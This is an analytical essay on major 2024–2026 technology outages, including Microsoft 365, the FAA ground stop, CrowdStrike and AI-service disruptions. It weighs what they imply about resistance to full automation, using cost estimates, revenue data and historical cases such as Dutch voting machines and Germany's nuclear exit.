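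Some hospital staff in Britain coped by using paper records, but hospitals also cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted some urgent cancer referrals. Financial firms in Taiwan confirmed some trades by fax, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عطل «مايكروسوفت» يكلّف شركات التأمين ما يصل إلى 500 مليون دولار*. British police forces asked people with urgent concerns to phone, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*.

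The outage supports part of the engineering objection to full automation. Automatic failover helped trigger the collapse, automatic redistribution spread it, and Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for a failure this broad. People had to find the defect and write the update, tasks that machines would have to do in a fully automated economy.

Yet the same automation had prevented many smaller outages. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that redirecting traffic from failed servers "happens often" and normally keeps the service resilient. Successful redirections rarely make the news, so a list of large outages makes this kind of automation look worse than it is. Microsoft plans to keep the automatic redirection but change its limits. McGreevy (2026) reports in *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic service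 outage* that the company also declared an internal "Code Red" to signal the problem's urgency.

### The US flight stoppage

American air traffic controllers receive radar data and talk to pilots over a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris owns and maintains for the FAA. In November 2026 L3Harris was replacing copper connections with fibre and installing new Juniper Networks routers. The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026) reports that the old routers dated from 2001 and that the FAA should have replaced them in 2006.

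On 13 November a technician installed one of the new routers at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and at several facilities that guide aircraft into and out of airports. Controllers lost signals on both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026).

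The FAA stopped departures, but emergency, police and military flights continued. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and controllers and pilots landed them safely using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports. Stopping departures left controllers with fewer flights to handle, much as rejecting some requests could have kept the overloaded servers running.

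L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had replaced a router three weeks earlier. The trouble had begun at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Air traffic is harder to interrupt than email because aircraft have to land before their fuel runs out. The controllers and pilots landed them in time with incomplete information, and a fully automated system would need to do the same.

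### Who or what was at fault

Everyone involved agrees that messages flooded the network after the router installation, but they disagree about why. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a preliminary account, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. He said an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, an undetected fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, and a "firestorm" of signals spread from a backup copper line.

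L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Juniper, said soon after the incident that the router had worked as intended, and on 1 December that it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, also considered the router sound. He told senators, "This was our vendor's error," as reported in MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company.

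All of them have an interest in the answer, and the investigation was still open in early December. WPXI (2026) reports that 68 routers of the same model were already running without this problem and that L3Harris did not explain why this one behaved differently. This makes a general fault in the model less likely, but it is consistent with an incompatibility that appears only under particular conditions.

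The network's design matters more to the question of fragility than how blame is divided. A technician's mistake or a broken cable at one remote site should not be able to disrupt 17 control centres. Bedford told Congress that the episode had exposed a design flaw, which the FAA had taken steps to address.

A router problem also disrupted the same airspace in November 2009, though without a national ground stop, and the FAA then adopted procedures for safer network changes. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* quotes Bedford as saying of these procedures, "I don't think those have been effective". The counter-case for gradual dependence relies on failures leading to repairs, but here the FAA responded to a failure and a similar one still occurred 17 years later on a larger scale.

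### How many flights

Published counts of cancelled flights range from about 9,000 to 20,000, mostly because they cover different days and different kinds of operator.

| Cancellations | Counted by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9,132 | FlightAware, a flight-tracking company | 13 November |
| About 12,462 | FAA | 13 November, including 9,082 by major airlines |
| More than 18,000 | Reuters | Three days |
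| 20,000 | Anderson Economic Group, from FlightAware data | Four days, 13 to 16 November |

FlightAware's count for the day differs by only 50 from the FAA's count for major airlines, so smaller operators probably explain most of the gap between the first two rows. The FAA warned that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation, according to MeriTalk. Some reports attribute the three-day total of 18,000 cancellations to the stoppage, as though they all happened that afternoon. Estimates of passengers affected range from about 1 million in Cyprus Mail's *FAA outage and high fares reshape Thanksgiving travel plans* (2026) to more than 1.5 million in Travel Noire.

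### Pausing upgrades and paying for new ones

The FAA paused further router installations and switched off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. It also said it would reconsider the timing of maintenance at remote sites, where crews usually work during the day. Crews at major air traffic facilities generally work at night, when a mistake would disrupt fewer flights.

Duffy asked Congress for $50 billion to finish modernising air traffic control, on top of the $12.5 billion it had approved the year before. Part of the money would pay for a new telecommunications network run by AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The Los Angeles Times describes the request as nearly double what he had sought before the stoppage, but MeriTalk quotes him saying "I want $50 billion" at a White House briefing on 13 October. So the stoppage seems to have strengthened an existing request. President Donald Trump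 said Congress now seemed "very receptive", though several lawmakers doubted it would approve the full amount.

Pausing installations also has risks, because an operator that stops maintenance to avoid one accident may end up with a different one. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and until it does, controllers will depend on equipment that was due for retirement twenty years ago. Bedford told Congress that without more investment, outdated technology would cause more delays and cancellations.

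### Two earlier outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update that took about 8.5 million Windows computers offline, according to the World Economic Forum. The outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Many computers crashed every time they started, so they could not download a fix and somebody had to repair them one by one. In a fully automated economy, robots would have to do those repairs, and they would need to run different software from the machines they were fixing.

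Semafor's *CrowdStrike’s IT outage costs companies over $5B* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike promised better testing and staggered releases, in which a company sends an update to a few machines first and stops if they fail. A staggered release would have caught CrowdStrike's error, which caused crashes almost immediately. But Microsoft released its July fix gradually, and the defect went unnoticed because the conditions that triggered it did not arise until November.

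The AWS outage of October 2025 knocked out access to thousands of major sites for much of the day, according to EMARKETER's *Microsoft, despite major Azure outage, sees cloud revenues surge 26%*. Amazon traced it to the automated system that maintains the internet address of one of its databases. Two copies of a program worked on the same address record at almost the same time, and one deleted what the other had just put in place. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand. The failure was a timing error in conventional automation and involved no AI model.

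### Faster patching with less testing

A patch is a software update that corrects a fault, often one that an attacker could use to break in. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to use the fault, but it also leaves less time to find out whether the patch breaks something else. Brett Goldstein, a cybersecurity professor and former chief information officer of Chicago, says he used to let patches "bake in" while other organisations discovered any problems. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) argues that organisations can no longer wait like this.

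AI has given organisations less time to install patches. In autumn 2026, researchers used it to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the patches immediately or take their systems offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. Organisations also have more patches to install. By Goldstein's figures, Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release.

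An invented example shows how this affects a firm's decision. A new patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $10 million, and this chance halves each week the firm waits, because other users find the faults. A successful attack on the unpatched system would cost $50 million. AI has sped up the search for flaws, raising the daily chance of such an attack from 0.01% to 0.1%.

| Wait before installing | Expected loss from a faulty patch | Total with slow attackers | Total with fast attackers |
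|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| One week | $100,000 | $135,000 | $450,000 |
| Two weeks | $50,000 | $120,000 | $750,000 |

If attackers become fast, the firm should install patches at once instead of waiting two weeks, which was best when attackers were slow. Its expected loss from outages caused by faulty patches then becomes four times as large, even though the patches are no worse than before. If the number of patches also triples, that loss becomes twelve times as large. Installing at once is still the right choice, because waiting would now cost the firm even more.

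The example also leaves out that waiting works only if other firms install the patch first and discover its faults. If every firm installs a patch on the day it appears, nobody gets a warning, and a bad patch can stop them all at once. By pushing firms to patch immediately, faster attacks could therefore turn scattered outages into common-cause failures.

Firms can still stagger installation across their own machines over a few hours, and AI might speed up testing as much as it has sped up the search for flaws. But Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not yet as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If he is right, the risk is especially high now and should fall as tools for testing and repair catch up.

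Goldstein wants a person who understands the system to approve every change before it goes live. The volume of patches makes this difficult. One reviewer who examined 1,100 fixes separately in a month of 21 eight-hour days would have about nine minutes for each. In practice, suppliers bundle many fixes and few firms need all of them, but human approval could still become a formality. The pressure that causes more faulty updates also gives firms a reason to automate the checking.

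### Which failures involved AI

Several other organisations had outages within days of the two large ones, and commentators quickly suspected AI. The stated causes provide little evidence that AI directly broke these systems.

| Failure | Stated cause | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Flawed security update | None reported |
| AWS, October 2025 | Timing error in conventional automation | None reported |
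| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Latent defect in a July fix | None, according to Microsoft |
| FAA network, November 2026 | Router installation, details disputed | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 2026 | Software bug | None reported |
| NSA internal network, November 2026 | Patching after the PHP alert, according to Jay Clayton | AI helped to find the flaws |
| Apple, November 2026 | Internal update | Unknown |

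None of these failures has been confirmed as caused by an AI system. Microsoft said that neither AI nor AI agents caused its outage, and in its final report it also ruled out the use of AI tools. Microsoft has an interest in denying AI's involvement because it sells such tools, but its detailed account explains the defect without any role for AI.

The NSA's outage has the clearest link to AI-driven patching. Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said patches installed after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both statements could be true, since installing patches is a normal part of maintenance. The Los Angeles Times also reported limited outages and delays elsewhere caused by the work on PHP.

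Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe that the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. That explanation fits the NSA case, but it doesn't fit the two most damaging failures well. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old connection that was about to be discontinued. Microsoft has not said what its faulty fix from July was for, so whether it was related to security is unknown.

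AI may also contribute indirectly by drawing attention and money away from maintenance. Goldstein argues that company boards have spent 18 months rewarding their technology teams for adopting AI quickly. He cites a 2026 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 40% of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic systems, and 62% said that pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas including security. The survey shows that neglect is common, but does not link it to AI or to any particular outage in November.

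### What the outages cost

Anderson Economic Group, an American consultancy, estimated that the Microsoft outage cost employers and users about $7 billion. According to Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft*, the firm assumed that most of the 430 million users suffered only inconvenience, but that up to 26 million on Thursday and 51 million on Friday lost enough working time to cause an economic loss. That is about $91 for each of those 77 million user-days. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of users who suffered a loss, and Patrick Anderson, the firm's chief executive, called it a starting point because the full extent was unknown. If people later caught up on their work, the true loss could be much smaller.

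The same consultancy estimated that the ground stop cost passengers more than $1.9 billion, according to Mathews (2026) in *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*. The firm counted delays and cancellations above the historical daily average over four days, then added up lost time, hotels, meals, transport and the value of abandoned trips. The estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the airlines' own losses and values an abandoned trip at only what it would have cost to take.

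The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* breaks this down by industry, including $1.94 billion in health care and $1.15 billion in banking. The $44 million in the headline must be an average over only about 120 companies, since the average over all 500 would be about $11 million. Parametrix thought the worldwide cost could reach $15 billion.

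| Estimate | Author | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Losses of Microsoft 365 users and their employers worldwide |
| $1.9 billion | Anderson Economic Group | Passengers' time and expenses after the ground stop |
| $300 million to $500 million | Morningstar DBRS, a credit-rating agency | Insured losses from the Microsoft outage |
| $5.4 billion | Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies from CrowdStrike's update, excluding Microsoft |
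| $400 million to $1.5 billion | Morningstar DBRS's comparison figure | Insured losses from CrowdStrike's update |

Anderson's $7 billion covers users everywhere, while Parametrix's $5.4 billion covers one group of large companies, so we can't tell from these figures whether the Microsoft outage was worse than CrowdStrike's. Insured losses are easier to compare, and they suggest that CrowdStrike's update caused at least as much insured damage as the Microsoft outage, and possibly several times more.

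*The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026), which Oxford Economics produced with Splunk, gives a larger estimate, putting the cost of downtime at $600 billion. The estimate is based on a survey of 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies, and their own estimates are a less direct measure than counts of cancelled flights. Splunk also benefits from a high figure because it sells software for monitoring computer systems.

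According to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026), Anderson Economic Group estimated that the Microsoft outage and the ground stop together cost the United States $6.1 billion. That is about 0.02% of a year's national output. Two such failures every month would cost about 0.24% a year, a serious waste that would still leave most automation profitable. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada caused direct losses of nearly $10.7 billion in today's money but affected far fewer people than the Microsoft outage, so losing electricity for a day evidently does much more harm to each person than losing email.

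Most of the loss fell on people who had no control over the faulty systems. If both estimates are right, insurance would cover between 4% and 7% of Anderson's $7 billion. Anderson pointed out that insurance only moves the cost from users to insurers. Microsoft may have to refund some subscriptions, but a refund for a day of email is small compared with the value of the work lost that day.

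## Use of AI, cloud services and electricity after failures

Users who lose a day's work through a supplier's mistake can cancel, switch to a rival or go back to doing the work by hand. If outages make people refuse automation, use should fall after a bad one, or at least grow more slowly than it otherwise would. AI services are a good test of this, because they fail often and most of their customers did the same work without them a few years ago.

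### AI services in 2025 and 2026

Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking website Downdetector, counted major disruption days in the United States for the AI assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51, or more than two days in every five that quarter. Gemini had seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

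Anthropic's revenue grew sharply over the same period. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion for the second quarter. That leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, up from about $0.38 billion a year earlier. Revenue in the quarter after the 39 bad days is a better test of how customers reacted, and it more than doubled.

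Growth then slowed. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to rivals' models improving relative to Anthropic's. Some customers may also have left because of outages, but total quarterly revenue isn't enough to separate the two reasons.

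Fast growth may have caused many of the disruptions. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) attributes the rise in outages to wider business adoption and heavier workloads. If so, revenue and outages would rise together even if every outage drove some customers away. Measuring how outages affected Anthropic's revenue would require comparing it with what the company would have earned with a reliable service, which nobody can observe.

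Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 a group of customers spent a year earlier, the same group would now be spending about $900, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. Net revenue retention can be this high even when many customers leave. If 100 customers each spend $1,000, and then 40 leave and the other 60 raise their spending to $15,000 each, total spending goes from $100,000 to $900,000, so net revenue retention is 900%.

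### Counting disruptions

Ookla counts a major disruption day when a service receives more than ten times its own median daily number of user reports. This adjusts for the service's size, but a service that normally gets 10 reports a day needs only 101 to cross the threshold, compared with more than 20,000 for one that normally gets 2,000. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025. If those months kept its median low, growth in users could have pushed some later days over the threshold even if the service had not become less reliable.

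Raw counts of reports have the opposite problem, because they make failures at small services look less serious. On 3 September 2026, several AI services failed on the same morning. American reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, roughly 1,400 for Claude and roughly 1,200 for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to Notebookcheck. Grok was down the longest, although it had the fewest reports of the three. Gemini drew about 500 reports although Google announced no outage, so some people may have been reporting the wrong service or a fault at their own end.

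The companies' own availability figures avoid these problems, though each company decides what counts as downtime. Uptime Institute (2026), which assesses data centres, gives the figure for Claude's API, the interface other firms' software uses to access the model. The other figures come from Notebookcheck.

| Service | Reported availability over 90 days | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
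| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude's website | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| Claude's API (to late April 2026) | 99.05% | About 20 hours |

The 99.9% uptime target typical of internal office tools would allow about 2.2 hours of downtime, and Claude was down for six to ten times that long. Uptime Institute calls 99.05% substandard for business use and warns that poor reliability may slow the adoption of AI in critical work. Customers still bought far more of Claude's services, possibly because they used it mostly for work that could wait, such as writing code. A firm that tolerates 20 lost hours in that work may not accept them in its payment system.

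### Three AI companies on one morning

The failures of 3 September overlapped so closely that many users suspected a single cause. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) give these times and explanations. Some reports call SpaceXAI by its older name, xAI.

| Service | Trouble began (Pacific time) | Resolved | Company's explanation |
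|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 | First fault fixed at 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers, without naming them. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it had agreed earlier in the year to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. But Anthropic had not said whether its own problems were connected, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic also runs Claude on computers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services reported no downtime that day.

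If the connection is real, a firm that used Claude and kept Grok as a backup would have lost both to the same failure, even though they come from competing companies. A firm could easily miss this risk when choosing suppliers, because a product's name doesn't show whose data center it runs in.

OpenAI's trouble would need a different explanation. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make the episode partly a cascading failure. The timing fits, because ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after the others, but OpenAI's stated cause and the difference in the services' size fit less well. If ChatGPT had ten times as many users as the other two services combined, and half of their users switched at once, its load would rise by only 5%. That would matter if ChatGPT was already near capacity, or if the new arrivals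 were unusually heavy users. Xinhua reported the next day that no public information confirmed a common cause.

Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers can't judge how likely such a failure is to happen again when suppliers don't explain it. He advised firms to use several AI models and keep fallback workflows, which assumes that they will keep using AI.

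A firm or government department that distrusts its AI supplier can switch to another without using less AI. The US Department of War fell out with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. In June 2026 the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). The dispute was not about reliability, and the figure is the department's own, but the move suggests that even a very large customer can replace one AI supplier with others in a few months.

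### CrowdStrike's customers

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 gave its customers an unusually good reason to leave. Two quarters later, CrowdStrike (2025) reported gross retention of 97%, down from about 98% before the outage. Gross retention is the share of the previous year's subscription revenue that existing customers still pay, excluding any extra products they have bought, so growth can't mask departures as it can in Anthropic's 900% figure. Losses of revenue from existing customers may therefore have risen by half, from 2% to 3%, but very few customers left.

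New sales suffered more than retention. In *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, which covered the quarter to October 2024, CrowdStrike described retention as stable, but growth in its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) had dropped to 27%. Growth was 20% in its July 2025 results and had started to recover in its October 2025 results.

| End of | Annual recurring revenue | Growth over a year |
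|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $3.86 billion | 32% |
| October 2024 | $4.02 billion | 27% |
| July 2025 | $4.66 billion | 20% |
| October 2025 | $4.92 billion | 23% |
| July 2026 | $5.84 billion | 25% |
| October 2026 | $6.26 billion | 27% |

Growth was already slowing before July 2024, as it usually does when a company gets larger, so the outage can't account for the whole fall. CrowdStrike also gave affected customers extra products for free, which would have helped retention and reduced new sales. Still, a drop of twelve percentage points in a year is the clearest sign of resistance in any of these company records. The drop lasted about a year and then reversed. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that retention had risen again in the quarter to July 2026. In the following quarter the company added a record $419 million of recurring revenue, according to *CrowdStrike Aktie*, a German report on the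 results.

Customers who left probably bought similar software elsewhere, because no firm can check every program on thousands of computers by hand. CrowdStrike also grew faster than SentinelOne, a smaller competitor. SentinelOne's recurring revenue rose by 21% in the year to October 2026, according to MarketBeat's *SentinelOne Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), while CrowdStrike's rose by 27%.

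CrowdStrike has since agreed to buy Zscaler, another large security company, for about $43.9 billion. About 8,000 of Zscaler's customers don't yet use CrowdStrike's products, according to TNOnline's *CrowdStrike reverte prejuízo, supera projeções e anuncia acordo para aquisição de empresa*. If regulators and shareholders approve the deal, thousands more organisations could come to depend on the company whose update caused the 2024 outage.

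### Cloud revenue at Amazon and Microsoft

AWS had an outage on 20 October 2025. Its revenue grew 20% year over year in the quarter before the outage and 24% in the quarter that included it.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure had a large outage nine days after Amazon's. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 26% in the quarter that included the outage, the same rate as in the previous quarter. EMARKETER reported that revenue had surged 26% "despite" the outage, but its figure was for the earlier quarter, which ended on 30 September, a month before the outage. Results covering Microsoft's email outage of November 2026 are not due until early 2027.

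Even revenue from the right quarter is a weak test of whether customers left. Large customers sign cloud contracts for a year or more, so a firm that decided to leave in October might still be paying in December. Moving is also slow, because engineers have to rewrite software that relies on one supplier's tools. Both companies also said in late 2025 that they had more demand than they could serve, so a new customer could take the place of one that left, and revenue would hardly change.

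### Electricity after 1965 and 2003

The record of electricity failures is much longer. On 9 November 1965 a badly set protective relay in Ontario disconnected a power line, and its load moved to the neighbouring lines. About 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost power, some for 13 hours. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, overgrown trees and a failed control-room alarm system began a cascade of failures that cut off power to about 50 million people.

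Neither blackout visibly affected national electricity consumption. According to the US Energy Information Administration, electricity sales grew by 39% in the five years to 1965 and by 46% in the five years after. They grew by about 8% between 2003 and 2007, slightly faster than in the four years before. Sales then stayed almost flat for more than a decade, but the usual explanations are a recession, more efficient lighting and appliances, and the decline of heavy industry.

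National totals may not show a regional reaction, since most Americans kept their power on both occasions. They also reflect air conditioning, population and prices, which affect consumption far more than a one-night outage does. Still, if people had cut back seriously on electricity, it would very likely show in sixty years of figures.

Governments and utilities responded to major blackouts by changing the rules for running the grid. After the 1965 blackout, utilities set up a reliability council in 1968 to coordinate their grids and write voluntary shared standards. New York City had another blackout in 1977, this time with widespread looting. Investigators of the 2003 blackout found that the Ohio utility where it started had broken several of the voluntary standards, and they recommended making them compulsory. Congress passed a law to do so in 2005, and the standards became enforceable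 in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

The record supports the claim that people respond to failures by repairing systems more often than by using them less. But binding rules followed the first failure only after 42 years and several large blackouts, and dependence on electricity grew throughout. If failures did far more harm, an economy might not have that long to learn from them.

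### What continued use can hide

People who can't leave a service keep using it whatever they think of it, so continued use after a failure becomes weaker evidence of acceptance as dependence grows. By 1965 almost nobody in New York could have gone back to gas lamps, because the lamps and most of the pipes that supplied them were gone. In 2026 most AI users could still write their own emails and code, so their decision to keep using AI is better evidence of what they want, although the failures they forgave were mild.

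They may also have forgiven those failures because they could do the work themselves. A programmer whose AI assistant stops for three hours can write code more slowly or take a break. Hospital staff used paper when Microsoft's email failed, and airline passengers could ask a person at the desk. These fallbacks limited the damage, so people had less reason to object. That tolerance may not extend to full automation, which would remove the fallbacks.

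Without a fallback, people might object much more strongly, or they might only want the machines back sooner, as Ukraine's army did with Starlink. Company accounts from 2026 can't show which would happen.

AI revenue can also rise while firms refuse to automate their most critical work. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on AI tools for its programmers and plans to let AI agents run its payments as well. After a bad outage, it cancels the payments project but doubles its spending on the programmers' tools. Its AI supplier earns more, even though the bank has decided to keep people in the job where failure would hurt most. Fragile infrastructure would stop full automation if enough firms made decisions like this one and kept to them for long enough.

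### Data that would show resistance

Cancelled projects would be the most direct sign, if the firm gave reliability as the reason and did not restart the project a year later. Another sign would be firms that had automated their customer service rehiring staff after an outage, which would show up in job advertisements within weeks. Researchers would also need to know whether the new staff did the work every day or were only on call for the next outage.

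Slower adoption is harder to see, because a firm hit by an outage may still adopt more AI than before. Researchers would have to compare it with similar firms that were not hit. In an invented example, 10% of firms in each group let AI run a critical function before an outage. A year later, the share is 14% among the firms that were hit and 18% among the others. If both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, the outage reduced the first group's increase by four percentage points.

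CrowdStrike's faulty update suits this comparison. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, so computers that were switched off during that time were mostly unaffected. The update could therefore have affected two firms with the same software very differently, for reasons unrelated to their views on automation. The comparison would work best between firms in the same region, since the update arrived during working hours in Asia and at night in America.

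Economists have used interruptions to AI to measure how much people rely on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in American shares declined while ChatGPT was down. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT, with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the ban, so many evidently preferred regaining access to working without ChatGPT.

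An official ban that leaves the technology working is weak evidence about distrust after a breakdown, and both studies cover dependence that was only months old. Researchers could use the same methods to follow firms for several years after an outage. They would need that long because CrowdStrike's growth took more than a year to turn around, and in a study that stopped after twelve months, a delay would have looked like a lasting retreat.

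## Cases of withdrawal and of manual fallback

Dutch voters stopped using voting computers in 2008 and still mark their ballots with a pencil. The change has lasted too long to be only a delay. This case, a German court ruling on voting machines, and Germany's exit from nuclear power are among the best historical evidence for the refusal argument. In many other cases, people kept the technology and added or restored a manual fallback.

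### Voting machines

By 2006 nearly every Dutch municipality used voting computers, mostly made by Nedap. That October, activists showed on television that a person with a few minutes alone with a Nedap machine could make it miscount by swapping its chips. They also picked up faint radio signals from the machines that revealed some votes. An official commission criticised the machines in 2007, the government withdrew their approval, and in 2008 it decided to stay with paper. In 2013 another commission recommended printing and counting ballots electronically, but voters still mark them in pencil. Software still adds up the totals from the polling stations.

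The Dutch government gave up its voting machines because people could tamper with them, possibly without anyone noticing. The machines had not broken down, and nobody found evidence that anyone had rigged an election.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in March 2009. About two million Germans had voted on Nedap machines in the 2005 federal election, and the court ruled this unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without specialist knowledge. It let the result stand because it saw no sign of errors. It did not ban voting machines altogether, but Germany has voted on paper ever since.

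The US Congress paid for new voting equipment in 2002, after Florida's punch cards had thrown the 2000 presidential election into doubt, and many counties bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. In a 2006 congressional race in Sarasota County, Florida, about 18,000 ballots cast on these machines showed no vote for either candidate, and the winning margin was 369 votes. Officials had no paper to recount, so they could not tell whether the voters had skipped the race or the machines had lost their votes.

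Florida switched to paper ballots the following year, and other states did the same over the next two decades. By 2024 about 98% of American votes had a paper record. But scanners still count most of those ballots, so this is a case of manual fallback. Officials depend on machines for a fast result and can count by hand if they doubt it.

### Nuclear power in Germany and Japan

Germany gave up a much more valuable technology, nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by an organisation that researches the future of AI, traces the exit to protests against a planned plant at Wyhl in the 1970s. The protests grew into national organisations, including the Green Party, and no new reactor construction began after 1982. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government later reversed the decision.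 In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant. Merkel's government returned to the phase-out within months, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023.

Nuclear plants produced about a fifth of Germany's electricity in 2010. According to an economic study cited by AI Impacts, closing the first half of them led to $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. Germany saved about $0.2 billion a year from avoided nuclear waste and accident risk. If these estimates are roughly right, a rich democracy can keep refusing a technology even when doing so costs far more than it saves.

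Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power has lasted, though its government has become less hostile to the technology. In May 2025 it told France it would stop blocking equal treatment of nuclear and renewable energy in EU law, according to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Germany Drops Opposition To Nuclear Power*.

Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened, has been returning to nuclear power. It had 54 reactors before the accident. AI Impacts writes that Japan shut them all down immediately, but the last one stopped in May 2012, fourteen months later. Japan's dependence on nuclear power ended gradually, as reactors went offline one at a time for routine inspections and officials did not let them restart.

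Japan's retreat from nuclear power was expensive because the country imports nearly all of its fuel. The government estimated that replacing the lost power cost about ¥3.6 trillion in the 2013 fiscal year. Two reactors ran briefly in 2012 and 2013, and lasting restarts under stricter safety rules began in 2015. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted. In January 2026 the company that had run the Fukushima plant restarted one of its other reactors. Nuclear power still supplies a much smaller share of Japan's electricity than it did before 2011.

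The severity of the failure therefore can't explain the difference between the two countries. Germany had domestic coal, growing wind and solar power, and power lines to its neighbours. It also had a decades-old anti-nuclear movement, and Fukushima gave it its chance. Japan had fewer alternatives, and its government wanted to restart the reactors.

Both countries changed how they generated electricity but did not reduce their dependence on it, much as CrowdStrike's departing customers probably bought security software from another company.

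### Klarna's human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced people with AI and then hired people again. In February 2024 it said its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote agents and promised customers that they could always speak to a person.

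Klarna kept using the assistant after the new hiring, which many people took as proof that AI had failed at the job. In November 2025 it said the software was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the hiring. That number is Klarna's own estimate, and the company had an interest in an impressive figure because it had just listed its shares. Even so, nothing suggests that it reduced its use of AI. It restored a manual fallback for customers whom the assistant served badly.

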